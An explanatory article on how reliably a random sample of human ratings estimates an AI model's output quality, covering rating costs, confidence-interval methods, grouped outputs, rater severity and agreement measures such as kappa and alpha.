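# How reliable is it to have people rate a small random sample of a model's outputs instead of all of them?

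## What does it mean to rate a sample of outputs instead of all of them?

Human evaluation of an AI model means that people read, watch or listen to the model's outputs and judge how good they are. Conversation, translation and summarising have no answer key, so researchers still use these judgements as the standard for checking every cheaper method. But a model can write far faster than anyone can read, and raters have to be paid. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan report in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025) that when the budget is tight, researchers usually have people rate a random sample of the outputs. Kim, in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), finds very little guidance on how large that sample needs to be.

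Suppose a chatbot has given 2,000 answers, and there is enough money to have people rate 100 of them as acceptable or not acceptable. Each answer is an output, which is a model's response to one input (papers on translation tend to say "item" or "segment"). A rater is a person who judges outputs, and a rating is one rater's judgement of one output. The 2,000 answers are the full set, of size N, and the 100 that people rate are the sample, of size n. Full evaluation means rating all N. The score is the percentage of answers marked acceptable.

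In a simple random sample, every possible group of 100 answers has the same chance of being chosen. An evaluator can draw such a sample by numbering the answers from 1 to 2,000 and having a computer pick 100 different numbers at random. Taking the first 100 answers of the day, or the 100 that a colleague found interesting, does not produce one.

Suppose the rater would mark 1,600 of the 2,000 answers acceptable if given time to rate them all. The true score is then 80%, though nobody knows this in advance. One random sample of 100 might contain 84 acceptable answers and another 77. The standard error is the typical distance between such estimates and the true score over repeated samples. Here it is about 4 percentage points, using a formula derived in the next section. A 95% confidence interval turns a single sample into a range. For the sample with 84 acceptable answers, the usual method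 gives about 77% to 91%. The 95% is how often the method succeeds over repeated samples, so if a hundred teams each drew their own sample, about 95 of their ranges would contain the true 80%. The other five or so teams would have no way of telling that their ranges had missed it.

### What a rating costs

Most of the cost is raters' time, which varies a lot from one output to the next. Zouhar and colleagues cite a 2024 translation campaign in which three-word items took under 10 seconds each and items of several sentences took more than 3 minutes. They found that the length of the source text predicted rating time only weakly (a correlation of 0.24). Texts that the models translated badly also tended to take longer to rate.

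More recent timings put a quick judgement of a short output at about a minute. In *F-Actor* (2026), a study of spoken dialogue systems, computer science researchers took 56.1 minutes on average to rate 60 dialogues. The time also depends on how the task is designed. In *Contrastive ESA*, by Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), professional translators took 77.8 seconds per passage when they saw one translation at a time and 53.7 seconds when they saw three side by side, partly because they had to read the source only once. A different group of translators, rating a different selection of systems, took 167.3 seconds when they saw one translation at a time.

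Rating takes much longer when outputs are longer or need closer reading. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) gives a rough internal estimate of 6 to 8 minutes to score a five-minute voice conversation on eight qualities, or about 35 hours in total for three raters to each score 100 conversations. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) report that clinicians averaged 10 minutes on each AI-written patient summary. Whole pieces of professional work, such as legal documents or financial analyses, take the longest. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of models on tasks from 44 occupations, experts took 109 minutes on average to review one output (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). That time costs $86 at median wages, though such experienced people probably charge more.

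Hourly prices vary just as widely. The crowdsourcing platform Prolific recommends paying participants at least $12 an hour and charges companies a fee of 42.857% on top, or a third for universities and charities (*What is your pricing?*). *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) prices the time clinicians spend writing scoring criteria at $100 an hour. Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for lawyers who teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

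These figures give a rough price for the 2,000 answers, with one rating each:

| Kind of rating | Time per answer | Price per hour | 100 answers | 2,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker, quick judgement | 1 minute | $12 plus company fee | $29 | $571 |
| Clinician, detailed form | 10 minutes | $100 | $1,667 | $33,333 |
| Industry expert, full work product | 109 minutes | about $47 | $8,600 | $172,000 |

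A team could probably afford to have every answer rated if it needs only one quick crowd judgement per answer and won't have to repeat the process. Sampling becomes hard to avoid when the judgement requires an expert, or when the team wants several ratings of each answer and has to collect them again for every new version of the model.

The crowd price in the table is also a low estimate, because it is calculated as if every rating were usable. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether the word "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers initially cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers excluded 56.1% of the workers and still had to pay them, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students were cheaper, at $68.75. Paying several people to label the same text multiplies the cost again, though it can stay low for simple work. *Annotation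 Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports about £0.41 per text for three crowd labels, including platform fees.

An automatic judge, meaning a language model or other program that scores outputs without a person, costs far less than human raters. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) puts the cost per output at about $0.60 for three one-minute crowd ratings and about $0.017 for the judge.

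### Three targets for one score

A result of "80% acceptable" can describe several things, and the value of rating every output depends on which one the evaluator means.

The narrowest claim is about the score that these particular raters would give the full set. Kim defines the problem this way, with people rating n of the N outputs to estimate the human rating of all N. In the running example, the score is uncertain only because nobody has read the other 1,900 answers. Rating those too would give the score exactly, at least if we accept the raters' marks as given and ignore whether the same people would repeat them next week.

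Evaluators usually want to draw a broader conclusion about what people in general would think of the answers. "People in general" might mean the chatbot's users or all practising doctors, but it rarely means just the three people who took the job. Different groups of raters can give very different scores. At a 2024 translation competition, raters scored English-to-Russian translations from 0 to 100, spending a median of 34 seconds on each. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, gave the same translations to another group, native Russian speakers with verified English, under nearly the same protocol. These raters took a median of 2.46 minutes and marked about five times as many errors. They scored all eight sources of translations, seven AI systems and one human reference, 13 to 19 points lower than the first group had.

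Sampling cannot explain that drop, since both groups scored the same 497 passages from each source. The new group's instructions included some extra examples of errors, so the change of raters may not account for all of the drop, though Popov and colleagues think the choice of raters may matter even more than the choice of protocol. Rating every passage in the competition would have made each group's score more precise but would not have changed the disagreement between them.

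Readers of published evaluations often cannot tell whose judgement a score represents. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers often left out the raters' training, language proficiency and pay, especially when people had rated model outputs.

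The broadest claim is about outputs the model hasn't produced yet. Someone deciding whether to release the chatbot cares about next month's answers, and the 2,000 existing ones matter only as evidence about those. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a similar distinction for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A model's accuracy on the benchmark can differ from its accuracy on the broader population of similar questions. Confidence intervals for the broader population are wider because they also account for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark. The same data can therefore show a clear difference between two models on the benchmark without showing which is better at similar questions in general.

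The same holds for the chatbot if the 2,000 questions are a random draw from everything that users will ask. Even after a rater has marked every answer and found 80% acceptable, the standard error for future answers is still about 0.9 percentage points. That is small, but it applies only if future questions and answers resemble the past ones. If the developer updates the model, or a new group of users asks harder questions, more ratings of the old answers will not make the estimate more accurate for the new ones.

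### Random error and bias

Two samples of 100 answers give different scores because they contain different answers. This random error makes the estimate too high in some samples and too low in others, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Bias, such as a rater's leniency, shifts the estimate in the same direction every time, and rating more answers doesn't reduce it.

Suppose the hired rater would accept 80% of the full set of 2,000 outputs, while the chatbot's users would accept 70% on average. If the rater marks a random sample of 100, the score typically misses the rater's own full-set figure by about 4 points and the users' figure by just under 11. If the team pays twenty times as much to have the rater mark all 2,000, the 4-point error disappears, but the score is still 10 points from the users' figure. A confidence interval doesn't include this gap, because its width reflects only random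 sampling error.

For this reason, a larger sample of quicker ratings can be worse than a smaller sample of slower ones. Popov and colleagues also hired professional translators, who took a median of 6.31 minutes per passage and found 4.66 errors in each, compared with 0.65 for the competition's raters. The competition's raters could rate about 1,100 passages in the time professionals need for 100. The larger sample would have much less random error, but its score would be 5 to 11 points above the professionals'. The comparison is imperfect because the professionals scored accuracy and fluency separately and the researchers averaged the two. The difference in scores counts as bias if the score is supposed to reflect expert judgement.

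Bias can also enter through the choice of outputs. An evaluator who saves money by picking the answers that are quickest to rate will probably get too many easy ones, and a bigger sample picked the same way will have the same bias. Rating every output removes this kind of bias because no outputs are left out.

### What the sample is for

The simplest use of a sample is to estimate one score. How precise the estimate must be depends on the decision. An interval from 77% to 91% may be enough for a team that would hold back any chatbot below 60%, but it is too wide to show whether a chatbot meets the 85% that another team has promised its customers.

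Comparing models is a different task from measuring how good one model is. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of how researchers evaluated generated text at the time, found that evaluation techniques concentrated on selecting the best model and did much less to establish how good that model was. Comparison often takes more outputs, since two good models may differ by 2 or 3 points, less than the standard error of a score from 100 answers. A severe rater distorts a comparison less, because they mark both models down. In the Russian translation data, the change of raters lowered every score, but the same systems stayed first and last. The effect did not cancel completely, since Unbabel-Tower70B fell from second place to fifth.

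An evaluator may also rate a sample to find failures, in which case the average score hardly matters. When GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, lost to a human professional in the *GDPval* comparisons, the researchers asked other experts how bad the losing output was. These experts marked roughly 3% of the failures as catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and insults to customers. If 10 of the chatbot's 2,000 answers are dangerous, a random sample of 100 will include an average of 0.5 dangerous answers, and more often than not it will include none. Correcting all ten would raise the full-set score by at most half a percentage point.

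## How far can a random sample's score be from the score of the full set?

If 80% of the chatbot's 2,000 answers are acceptable, 95% of random samples of 100 will give a score within about 7.6 percentage points of 80%. The margin depends on how evenly the answers split between acceptable and unacceptable, and on how many of them people rate. It covers only sampling error and treats each answer's mark as fixed, so disagreement between raters adds further error.

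We can derive the 7.6 by marking each acceptable answer 1 and each unacceptable answer 0, so that the average mark is the share of acceptable answers. The variance of the marks, σ², is the average squared distance between a mark and the full-set average. Here 1,600 marks are 0.2 above the average of 0.8 and 400 are 0.8 below it, so σ² = 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. For yes-or-no marks, the variance is always p(1 − p), where p is the share of acceptable answers in the full set.

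Suppose first that the evaluator puts each answer back before drawing the next one. The draws are then independent, so their variances add, and the sum of n marks has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², so the average has variance σ²/n.

Nobody wants to pay for rating the same answer twice, so in practice evaluators draw without replacement. Each draw then slightly changes the odds for the next: once an acceptable answer has left the pool, the next one is a little less likely to be acceptable. Any two draws therefore have a small negative covariance, c (covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together). To find c, imagine drawing all N answers. Their total is the same every time, so its variance is zero. That variance consists of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, which means that Nσ² + N(N − 1)c = 0, and c = −σ²/(N − 1).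 For a sample of n, the variance of the sum is nσ² + n(n − 1)c. Putting in the value of c and dividing by n² gives:

variance of the sample's score = (σ²/n) × (N − n)/(N − 1)

*Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (Saldías, Foster and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula for a rater who scores n of N translated segments. Statisticians call the second factor the finite population correction. For a sample of 100 of the 2,000 answers, the variance is (0.16/100) × 1,900/1,999 = 0.00152. The standard error is the square root of the variance, or 3.9 points. About 95% of samples score within 1.96 standard errors of the full set's score.

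| Answers rated | Share of the 2,000 | 95% margin for the full set | 95% margin for future answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5% | ±11.0 points | ±11.1 points |
| 100 | 5% | ±7.6 | ±7.8 |
| 400 | 20% | ±3.5 | ±3.9 |
| 1,000 | 50% | ±1.8 | ±2.5 |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0 | ±1.8 |

### The number rated and the share rated

The size of the full set affects the margin only through the correction, which stays close to 1 until people rate a sizeable share of the outputs. A sample of 100 has a margin of ±7.4 points if it comes from 1,000 answers and ±7.8 if it comes from a million. A rule such as "rate 5% of the outputs" gives very different precision depending on the size of the full set. Five percent of 200 answers is 10 answers, with a margin of about ±24 points, while 5% of a million is 50,000, with a margin of ±0.3.

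The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many ratings when the sample is a small part of the full set. The correction lowers that multiple as the sample grows. Halving the margin of a 100-answer sample takes a total of 348 answers, and halving that of a 400-answer sample takes 1,000. At the clinician's price of about $16.67 per answer, going from 100 to 400 answers costs $5,000 and narrows the margin by 4.1 points. Going from 400 to 1,000 costs another $10,000 and narrows it by less than 2 points.

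The margin also depends on σ. With 100 answers rated, the margin is ±9.6 points if half of the full set is acceptable and ±4.2 if 95% is. On a graded scale, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, which an evaluator has to estimate from the sample or from earlier ratings. Saldías and colleagues measured the error of random samples on human ratings of translations from 2020, with scores from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). They drew 100 samples at each size, from 5% to 50% of the segments one rater had scored for one translation system. On average, the sample's score differed from the rater's full score by 0.17 points for English to German and 0.29 for Chinese to English. The Chinese samples were larger because each rater had scored about 1,000 segments, compared with 710 for German, so the bigger error must come from scores that varied more. They stopped at 50% because larger random samples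 have very little error left to reduce.

### Future outputs

The correction no longer applies when the evaluator wants to know about outputs that the model has yet to produce. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an unseen, infinite population of questions. When N is infinite, the correction equals 1 and the variance is σ²/n. Rating all 2,000 answers then gives a standard error of 0.9 points for future answers and a margin of ±1.8 points, the same margin that rating 1,000 of them gives for the full set's score.

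Wang (2025) argues in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that most tests call for this wider margin. One of Wang's exceptions is a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where the aim is to know the answers to those questions. An audit of 2,000 answers that a chatbot has already sent to customers would be another exception, because only the full set matters, so the calculation should include the correction.

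### Small samples and scores near 0% or 100%

The margins in the table start from a known true score. A real evaluator has only the sample, and the textbook method uses the sample's own share of acceptable answers, p̂, in place of the true one:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

This interval, called the Wald interval, relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent marks approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor when n is small or the true share is close to 0% or 100%, because a bell curve is symmetrical and extends forever, while a percentage can't go below 0 or above 100. A sample that happens to contain too many good answers also gives both a score that is too high and a standard error that is too small, so the interval is narrowest in some of the cases where it is most wrong. For example, if all 20 answers in a sample are acceptable, the Wald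 interval runs from 100% to 100%.

Suppose a rater accepts 19 of 20 answers. The usual methods then give these 95% ranges:

| Method | Range for 19 acceptable out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Textbook (Wald) | 85.4% to 104.6% |
| Wilson | 76.4% to 99.1% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 75.1% to 99.9% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 76.2% to 98.8% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 78.9% to 99.5% |

Wilson's method, from 1927, calculates the standard error separately for each possible true share and keeps every share that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the sample's result. If the true share were 76.4%, the standard error would be 9.5 points, and the observed 95% would lie exactly 1.96 of those above it. That makes 76.4% the lower limit. Solving for both limits gives the formula, with z = 1.96:

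[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The exact method calculates the probability of each possible count directly instead of approximating it with a bell curve. It rules out 75%, for example, because a chatbot with that true share would give 19 or more acceptable answers out of 20 less than 2.5% of the time. Its intervals contain the true share in at least 95% of samples, and often in many more, so they are wider than necessary.

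A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which weights each possible true share by how plausible it was before anyone saw the ratings. The uniform prior gives every share from 0% to 100% equal weight, and the Jeffreys prior puts more weight near the two ends. Combining the uniform prior with 19 acceptable answers and one unacceptable one gives the probability distribution Beta(20, 2), and the interval is its middle 95%. Given the prior, the true share has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval. Many people mistakenly read an ordinary confidence interval this way.

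If the chatbot's true score is 80%, about 7% of samples of 20 contain 19 or 20 acceptable answers, and the textbook interval for each of those samples excludes 80%. It also excludes 80% for some samples with too few acceptable answers. Coverage is the share of samples whose interval contains the true score, and here it is 92.1% for the textbook interval and 95.6% for Wilson's.

Rating more outputs doesn't steadily make the textbook 95% interval more reliable. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated exactly how often the interval contains the true share and found that this rate jumps up and down as the sample grows. When the true share is 20% (or 80%, by symmetry), the interval contains it 94.6% of the time with 30 outputs but only 92.8% with 98. With 100 outputs, the rate drops from 95.2% to 91.1% when the true share changes from 10.6%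 to 10.7%.

These jumps happen because a sample of n yes-or-no marks can produce only n + 1 different scores. Their most extreme example has a true share of 0.5%, which could be the share of a chatbot's answers that are dangerous. If a sample of 591 contains one dangerous answer, the textbook interval just reaches 0.5%, but with one in 592 it ends at 0.4997% and misses the true share. About 15% of samples contain exactly one dangerous answer, so a single extra rating lowers the coverage from 94.5% to 79.2%.

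Many textbooks allow the interval only if the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5, or at least 10. Brown and colleagues showed that even in very large samples, coverage can still fall to 87.5% or below with a minimum of 5, and to 92.6% or below with a minimum of 10. They recommended the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of 40 or fewer. For larger samples they preferred the Agresti–Coull interval, which is roughly what the textbook formula gives after adding two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures.

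### Simulations and the case for the textbook interval

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem), tested the methods on simulated evaluations. They picked 100 true scores at random between 0% and 100%. For each score, they generated 200 sets of pass-or-fail results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100), for a total of 80,000 simulated evaluations. They ran the experiment five times with different random numbers.

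With a sample size of 100, the textbook 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates error by repeatedly drawing new samples from the original sample, also fell short of 95%. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at both small and large sample sizes.

The main experiment favoured the Bayesian method, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true scores from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior. When they drew scores clustered around 83% instead, the Bayesian intervals were too wide, though the excess shrank fairly quickly as n grew. The Wilson method is also less reliable in some cases. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) tests it across a wide range of cases and reports a lowest coverage of 89%, for 11 outputs and a true share of 95%. In most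 cases, coverage was within 2.5 points of the target.

Miller still recommends the textbook interval for evaluations with many questions and considers the bootstrap unnecessary there. Wang writes that the central limit theorem applies once n is above 100. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the textbook method is usually good enough when its assumptions hold. But they object that an evaluator can't easily know in advance how large the sample must be, and that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse when n is large.

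For a middling score from 100 or more outputs, the choice rarely matters much. The sample with 84 acceptable answers out of 100 has a textbook interval of 77% to 91% and a Wilson interval of 76% to 90%. Few decisions would turn on that. But Wilson takes one line of code, so there is little reason to use anything else for yes-or-no marks. (None of these intervals includes the finite population correction, so they are somewhat too wide if people have rated a large part of the full set.)

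Very small samples remain a problem with any method. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations for evaluations with fewer than 100 outputs and also warns against the bootstrap. The resulting software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 outputs. Arawjo also found that the Bayesian method for comparing two models on the same questions gets worse beyond about 125 questions, so a method that suits small samples can't always replace the standard one for larger samples.

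### Outputs that come in groups

So far the evaluator has drawn single answers at random, but it is often more convenient to pick whole conversations and rate every answer in them, or to have the model answer each prompt several times. Answers from one conversation share a topic, a user and perhaps an early misunderstanding, so they tend to be good or bad together. A second answer from the same conversation therefore adds less information than an answer from a different one.

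The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is 0 if two answers from the same conversation are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if every conversation is either all acceptable or all unacceptable. When the sample contains m answers from each conversation, the variance of its score is larger than for separately drawn answers by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

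The 1 is an answer's own variance, and the rest comes from its covariance with each of the other m − 1 answers in its group.

Suppose the 2,000 answers come from 400 conversations of five answers each, and ρ is 0.3. The evaluator picks 20 conversations at random and has people rate all 100 answers in them. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of that, about 1.48, so the margin grows from ±7.6 points to ±11.3. The 100 ratings give about as much precision as 45 ratings of separately drawn answers. Longer conversations would not help much, because 20 conversations of any length can't give more precision than 20/0.3, or about 67, separately drawn answers.

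Repeated answers to one prompt work the same way. Miller gives an example in which questions range evenly from ones the model always fails to ones it always gets right. A third of the variance then comes from differences between questions, and the rest from the model answering the same question differently each time. This makes ρ one third, so five answers to each of 20 prompts would have a design effect of 2.3.

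A simple random sample of single answers avoids the problem when estimating the full set's score, because the formula holds for any fixed set of 2,000 marks, grouped or not. The grouping does affect estimates for future conversations, even after people have rated everything, because the 2,000 answers come from only 400 conversations. With ρ at 0.3, the margin for future answers is ±2.6 points instead of ±1.8.

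The measured effect of grouping on the standard error ranges from slight to threefold. In 2024 Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models with and without an adjustment for groups. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the adjustment tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test with only three or four questions per passage, the increase was only from 0.46 to 0.51. These tests are scored automatically, so the results show how strongly outputs can resemble each other but don't give the value of ρ for human ratings of a particular chatbot.

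Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew samples of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems with many variants of each template. The score had a standard error of 2.7 points when the sample had one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points when it had ten variants from each of ten templates. The intraclass correlation was about 0.74, so a model that solved one variant usually solved the others. Textbook confidence intervals were about equally wide in both cases, and with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

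On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, tasks from the same code repository were much less alike, with a ρ of about 0.037. Even with ρ this small, picking 20 tasks from each of two repositories gave a standard error of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 tasks picked at random from the whole set.

Qiu also found that the simple design effect could be quite inaccurate when the number of groups was limited. For the ten maths templates, it predicted a standard error 2.8 times that of the 100-template sample, but the measured ratio was 3.5. The finite population correction explained the gap. The 100-template sample included a large share of the available templates, with 30 of the 40 at one difficulty level, so its error was smaller than the simple formula predicted. When evaluators sample whole groups, the correction depends on the share of groups sampled as well as the share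 of outputs.

The Wilson interval doesn't correct for grouping, because it also treats every output as independent. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) reports Wilson intervals for repeated trials that shared a prompt, along with intervals that account for the groups by resampling whole groups instead of single trials. The group-based intervals were typically 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson ones.

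Resampling whole groups needs a fair number of groups. With Qiu's ten templates, it raised coverage from 51% to 85%, still well short of 95%. Qiu got better results by estimating ρ from other data, such as a pilot study or earlier evaluations, and widening the textbook interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. This gave coverage of 93% to 98% on the grouped maths samples. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, Miller's adjusted standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples, and only a Bayesian model with the groups built in had the right coverage at every sample size.

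The problem is usually easier to avoid when choosing which answers to rate. If the chatbot's conversations are all the same length, 100 ratings give a margin of under ±8 points when they cover one random answer from each of 100 conversations, compared with more than ±11 when they cover five answers from each of 20. The smaller margin takes extra reading time, because raters have to read the start of 100 conversations instead of 20.

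## What does disagreement between raters do to the result?

The margins so far assume that each answer has a fixed rating, but one rater may accept an answer that another rejects, and the same rater may judge it differently later. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed their rating when they rated an item again after a short interval. Such changes largely average out as people rate more answers, but a rater's consistent strictness or leniency does not.

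### Three sources of error

*How Far Are We?* (2026), a comparison of language models and human experts in mathematical modelling contests, uses a standard model that splits each score into four parts:

score = overall average + output effect + rater effect + remainder

The output effect is how much better or worse this output is than the average output. The rater effect is the rater's severity. The remainder is rating noise, which includes slips, changes of mood, and a rater's dislike of this particular output.

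Now take the average score of n outputs, each with K ratings, when R raters share the work equally and get their outputs at random. That average contains n separate output effects and nK separate remainders, but only R rater effects, however many outputs each person rates. If these are all independent, dividing each variance by its number of separate draws, as in σ²/n, gives:

variance of the average = (output variance)/n + (rating noise)/(nK) + (variance of rater severity)/R

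Only the first two terms shrink as people rate more outputs. For the score of a fixed full set, the finite population correction multiplies the first term, so that term reaches zero once people have rated every output, but the other two terms remain.

In the running example, the variance of one rater's marks was 0.16. Suppose 0.10 of that comes from real differences between answers and 0.06 from noise, and that severity has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If three raters share the work, severity has a standard error of 5/√3, or 2.9 points, which by itself gives a margin of ±5.7 points. Adding the other two terms, with one rating per answer, gives these 95% margins for the full set's score:

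| Answers rated | 1 rater | 3 raters | 10 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±12.5 points | ±9.6 | ±8.3 |
| 400 | ±10.5 | ±6.7 | ±4.8 |
| 2,000 | ±9.9 | ±5.8 | ±3.3 |

Ten people who mark 40 answers each give a more precise score than three people who mark all 2,000 between them, for a fifth of the ratings. (Whether to collect several ratings of each answer is a separate choice, which the next section takes up.)

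These margins assume that the evaluator already knows how much severity varies between raters. Three raters are too few to show how much people in general differ, so an evaluator who has to estimate the variation from the same three should replace the multiplier 1.96 with 4.30, the value for three observations. This widens the severity margin from ±5.7 points to about ±12.4.

If a company only wants to know what its own three reviewers think, the formula doesn't need the term for differences in rater severity. If the score should represent users in general, the formula assumes that the raters are a random sample of those users. It therefore doesn't account for the bias that results when the pool of raters is more lenient than users in general.

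### How much raters differ in severity

Reviewers differed widely in how harshly they scored a set of 2,611 job interviews that an AI agent conducted between March and August 2026. They scored the recordings on nine qualities, such as audio quality and response delay. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, found that one reviewer's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below another's on interviews from the same batches. The batch an interview came from explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while the batch and the reviewer's identity together explained 16.2%.

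The stricter reviewer joined in May and then scored about half of each batch. That alone lowered the average by about 0.4 standard deviations, roughly six times the standard error from sampling 200 interviews. Because the agent was improving at the same time, the raw average looked flat, rising by 0.002 standard deviations a month, while the average adjusted for reviewers rose by 0.102. Scores from the one reviewer who scored every batch rose at a similar rate, 0.124 a month, without adjustment.

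A single correction for strictness would not have worked for every quality. The stricter reviewer scored response delay 1.40 standard deviations lower than the other did, but conversation structure only 0.13 lower, and the two agreed about whether the video froze. Zhang and Esposito attribute this pattern to raters differing more over how long a pause is too long than over whether something happened. The reviewer who was stricter overall was more lenient about critical failures, flagging 2.0% of interviews while the other flagged 5.0%.

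Other evaluations have found much smaller differences between raters. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that pairs of trained raters who had scored the same school essays differed in average severity by only 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025), where three people scored code written by models, the variance between raters was 0.0014, compared with 2.8027 from all other sources. If the scores are treated as independent, differences in severity would add as much uncertainty to the average score as everything else combined only after about 6,000 scores. An evaluator can't assume that differences between raters will be large or small without checking.

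Evaluators can check for differences between raters by having them score some of the same outputs. Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two raters and keeping at least one rater across all batches. The evaluator can then estimate each rater's severity from the shared outputs and subtract the differences. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) builds the same idea into a statistical model that estimates each rater's severity along with each comment's score. Overlap puts all the scores on one rater's scale, but neither method shows which rater is right or whether users share that rater's standards.

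### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is percent agreement, the share of outputs that two raters mark the same way. It can be high by chance. Two people who each accept 90% of answers at random will agree on 82% of them on average, with both accepting 81% and both rejecting 1%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement above chance with the most that was possible:

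kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each mark, so the same percent agreement can produce very different kappas. Here are two cases in which a pair of raters agree on 90 of 100 answers and the ten disagreements split evenly, with each rater the lenient one in five:

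| Both accept | Both reject | Disagree | Chance agreement | Kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 82% | 0.44 | 0.16 to 0.73 |
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.68 to 0.92 |

If chance agreement between raters is 82%, then 90% agreement is 8 points above chance, out of a possible 18. If chance agreement is 50%, the same 90% is 40 points above it, out of a possible 50.

Krippendorff's alpha divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected if all the marks were shuffled among the outputs, then subtracts the result from 1. For the two cases above, it is 0.45 and 0.80, almost the same as kappa. Alpha also handles more than two raters, outputs that some raters skipped, and graded scales on which a small disagreement counts less than a large one.

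Real data show the same effect. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, classified random samples of 100 political texts for each of 14 tasks. The three agreed 90% of the time on average about whether US diplomats were discussing commercial issues, with an alpha of 0.37. They agreed 88% of the time about whether World Bank loan conditions concerned fiscal policy, but alpha was 0.73. In four tasks where fewer than 14% of labels were positive, including the one about diplomats, agreement was above 85% and alpha was below 0.45.

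Kappa and alpha are also unstable when there are so few cases of the rarer label. In the first row of the table, if one rater had accepted one of the five answers that both rejected, kappa would fall from 0.44 to 0.36. The same change in the second row would lower it only from 0.80 to 0.78. A kappa of 0.44 from 100 answers could therefore reflect either poor or good agreement.

Elangovan and colleagues question whether the correction for chance always makes sense. The correction suits raters who guess when they are unsure, but conscientious raters may agree on 90% of answers because 90% of the answers are plainly fine. They also note that an alpha below 0.67 is conventionally considered unreliable, and cite a 2019 survey in which evaluations of generated text averaged 0.62. Publishing the counts in the first three columns of the table, along with each rater's own acceptance rate, is more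 informative because readers can then see whether a low kappa comes from frequent disagreement or from a shortage of bad answers.

### Agreement depends on which outputs people rate

If raters are interchangeable, kappa is roughly the share of the variance in marks that comes from real differences between outputs. In the running example, that is 0.10 out of 0.16, or about 0.6. If the sampled outputs are all about equally good, they differ little from one another, so kappa is low even if the raters are just as careful.

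The same thing happens when people compare two outputs instead of marking one. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) paid five experts to rank reports that AI research systems had written in answer to scientific questions. Pairs of experts agreed on 55.0% of comparisons across six systems. They agreed on 55.3% of comparisons between the two best systems, which were close in quality, and on 73.1% of comparisons between a strong system and the weakest one. The method of counting ties made an even bigger difference. These figures count it as a disagreement when one expert called a tie and the other chose a winner. When Hwang and colleagues gave credit for those cases, overall agreement rose to 82.9%.

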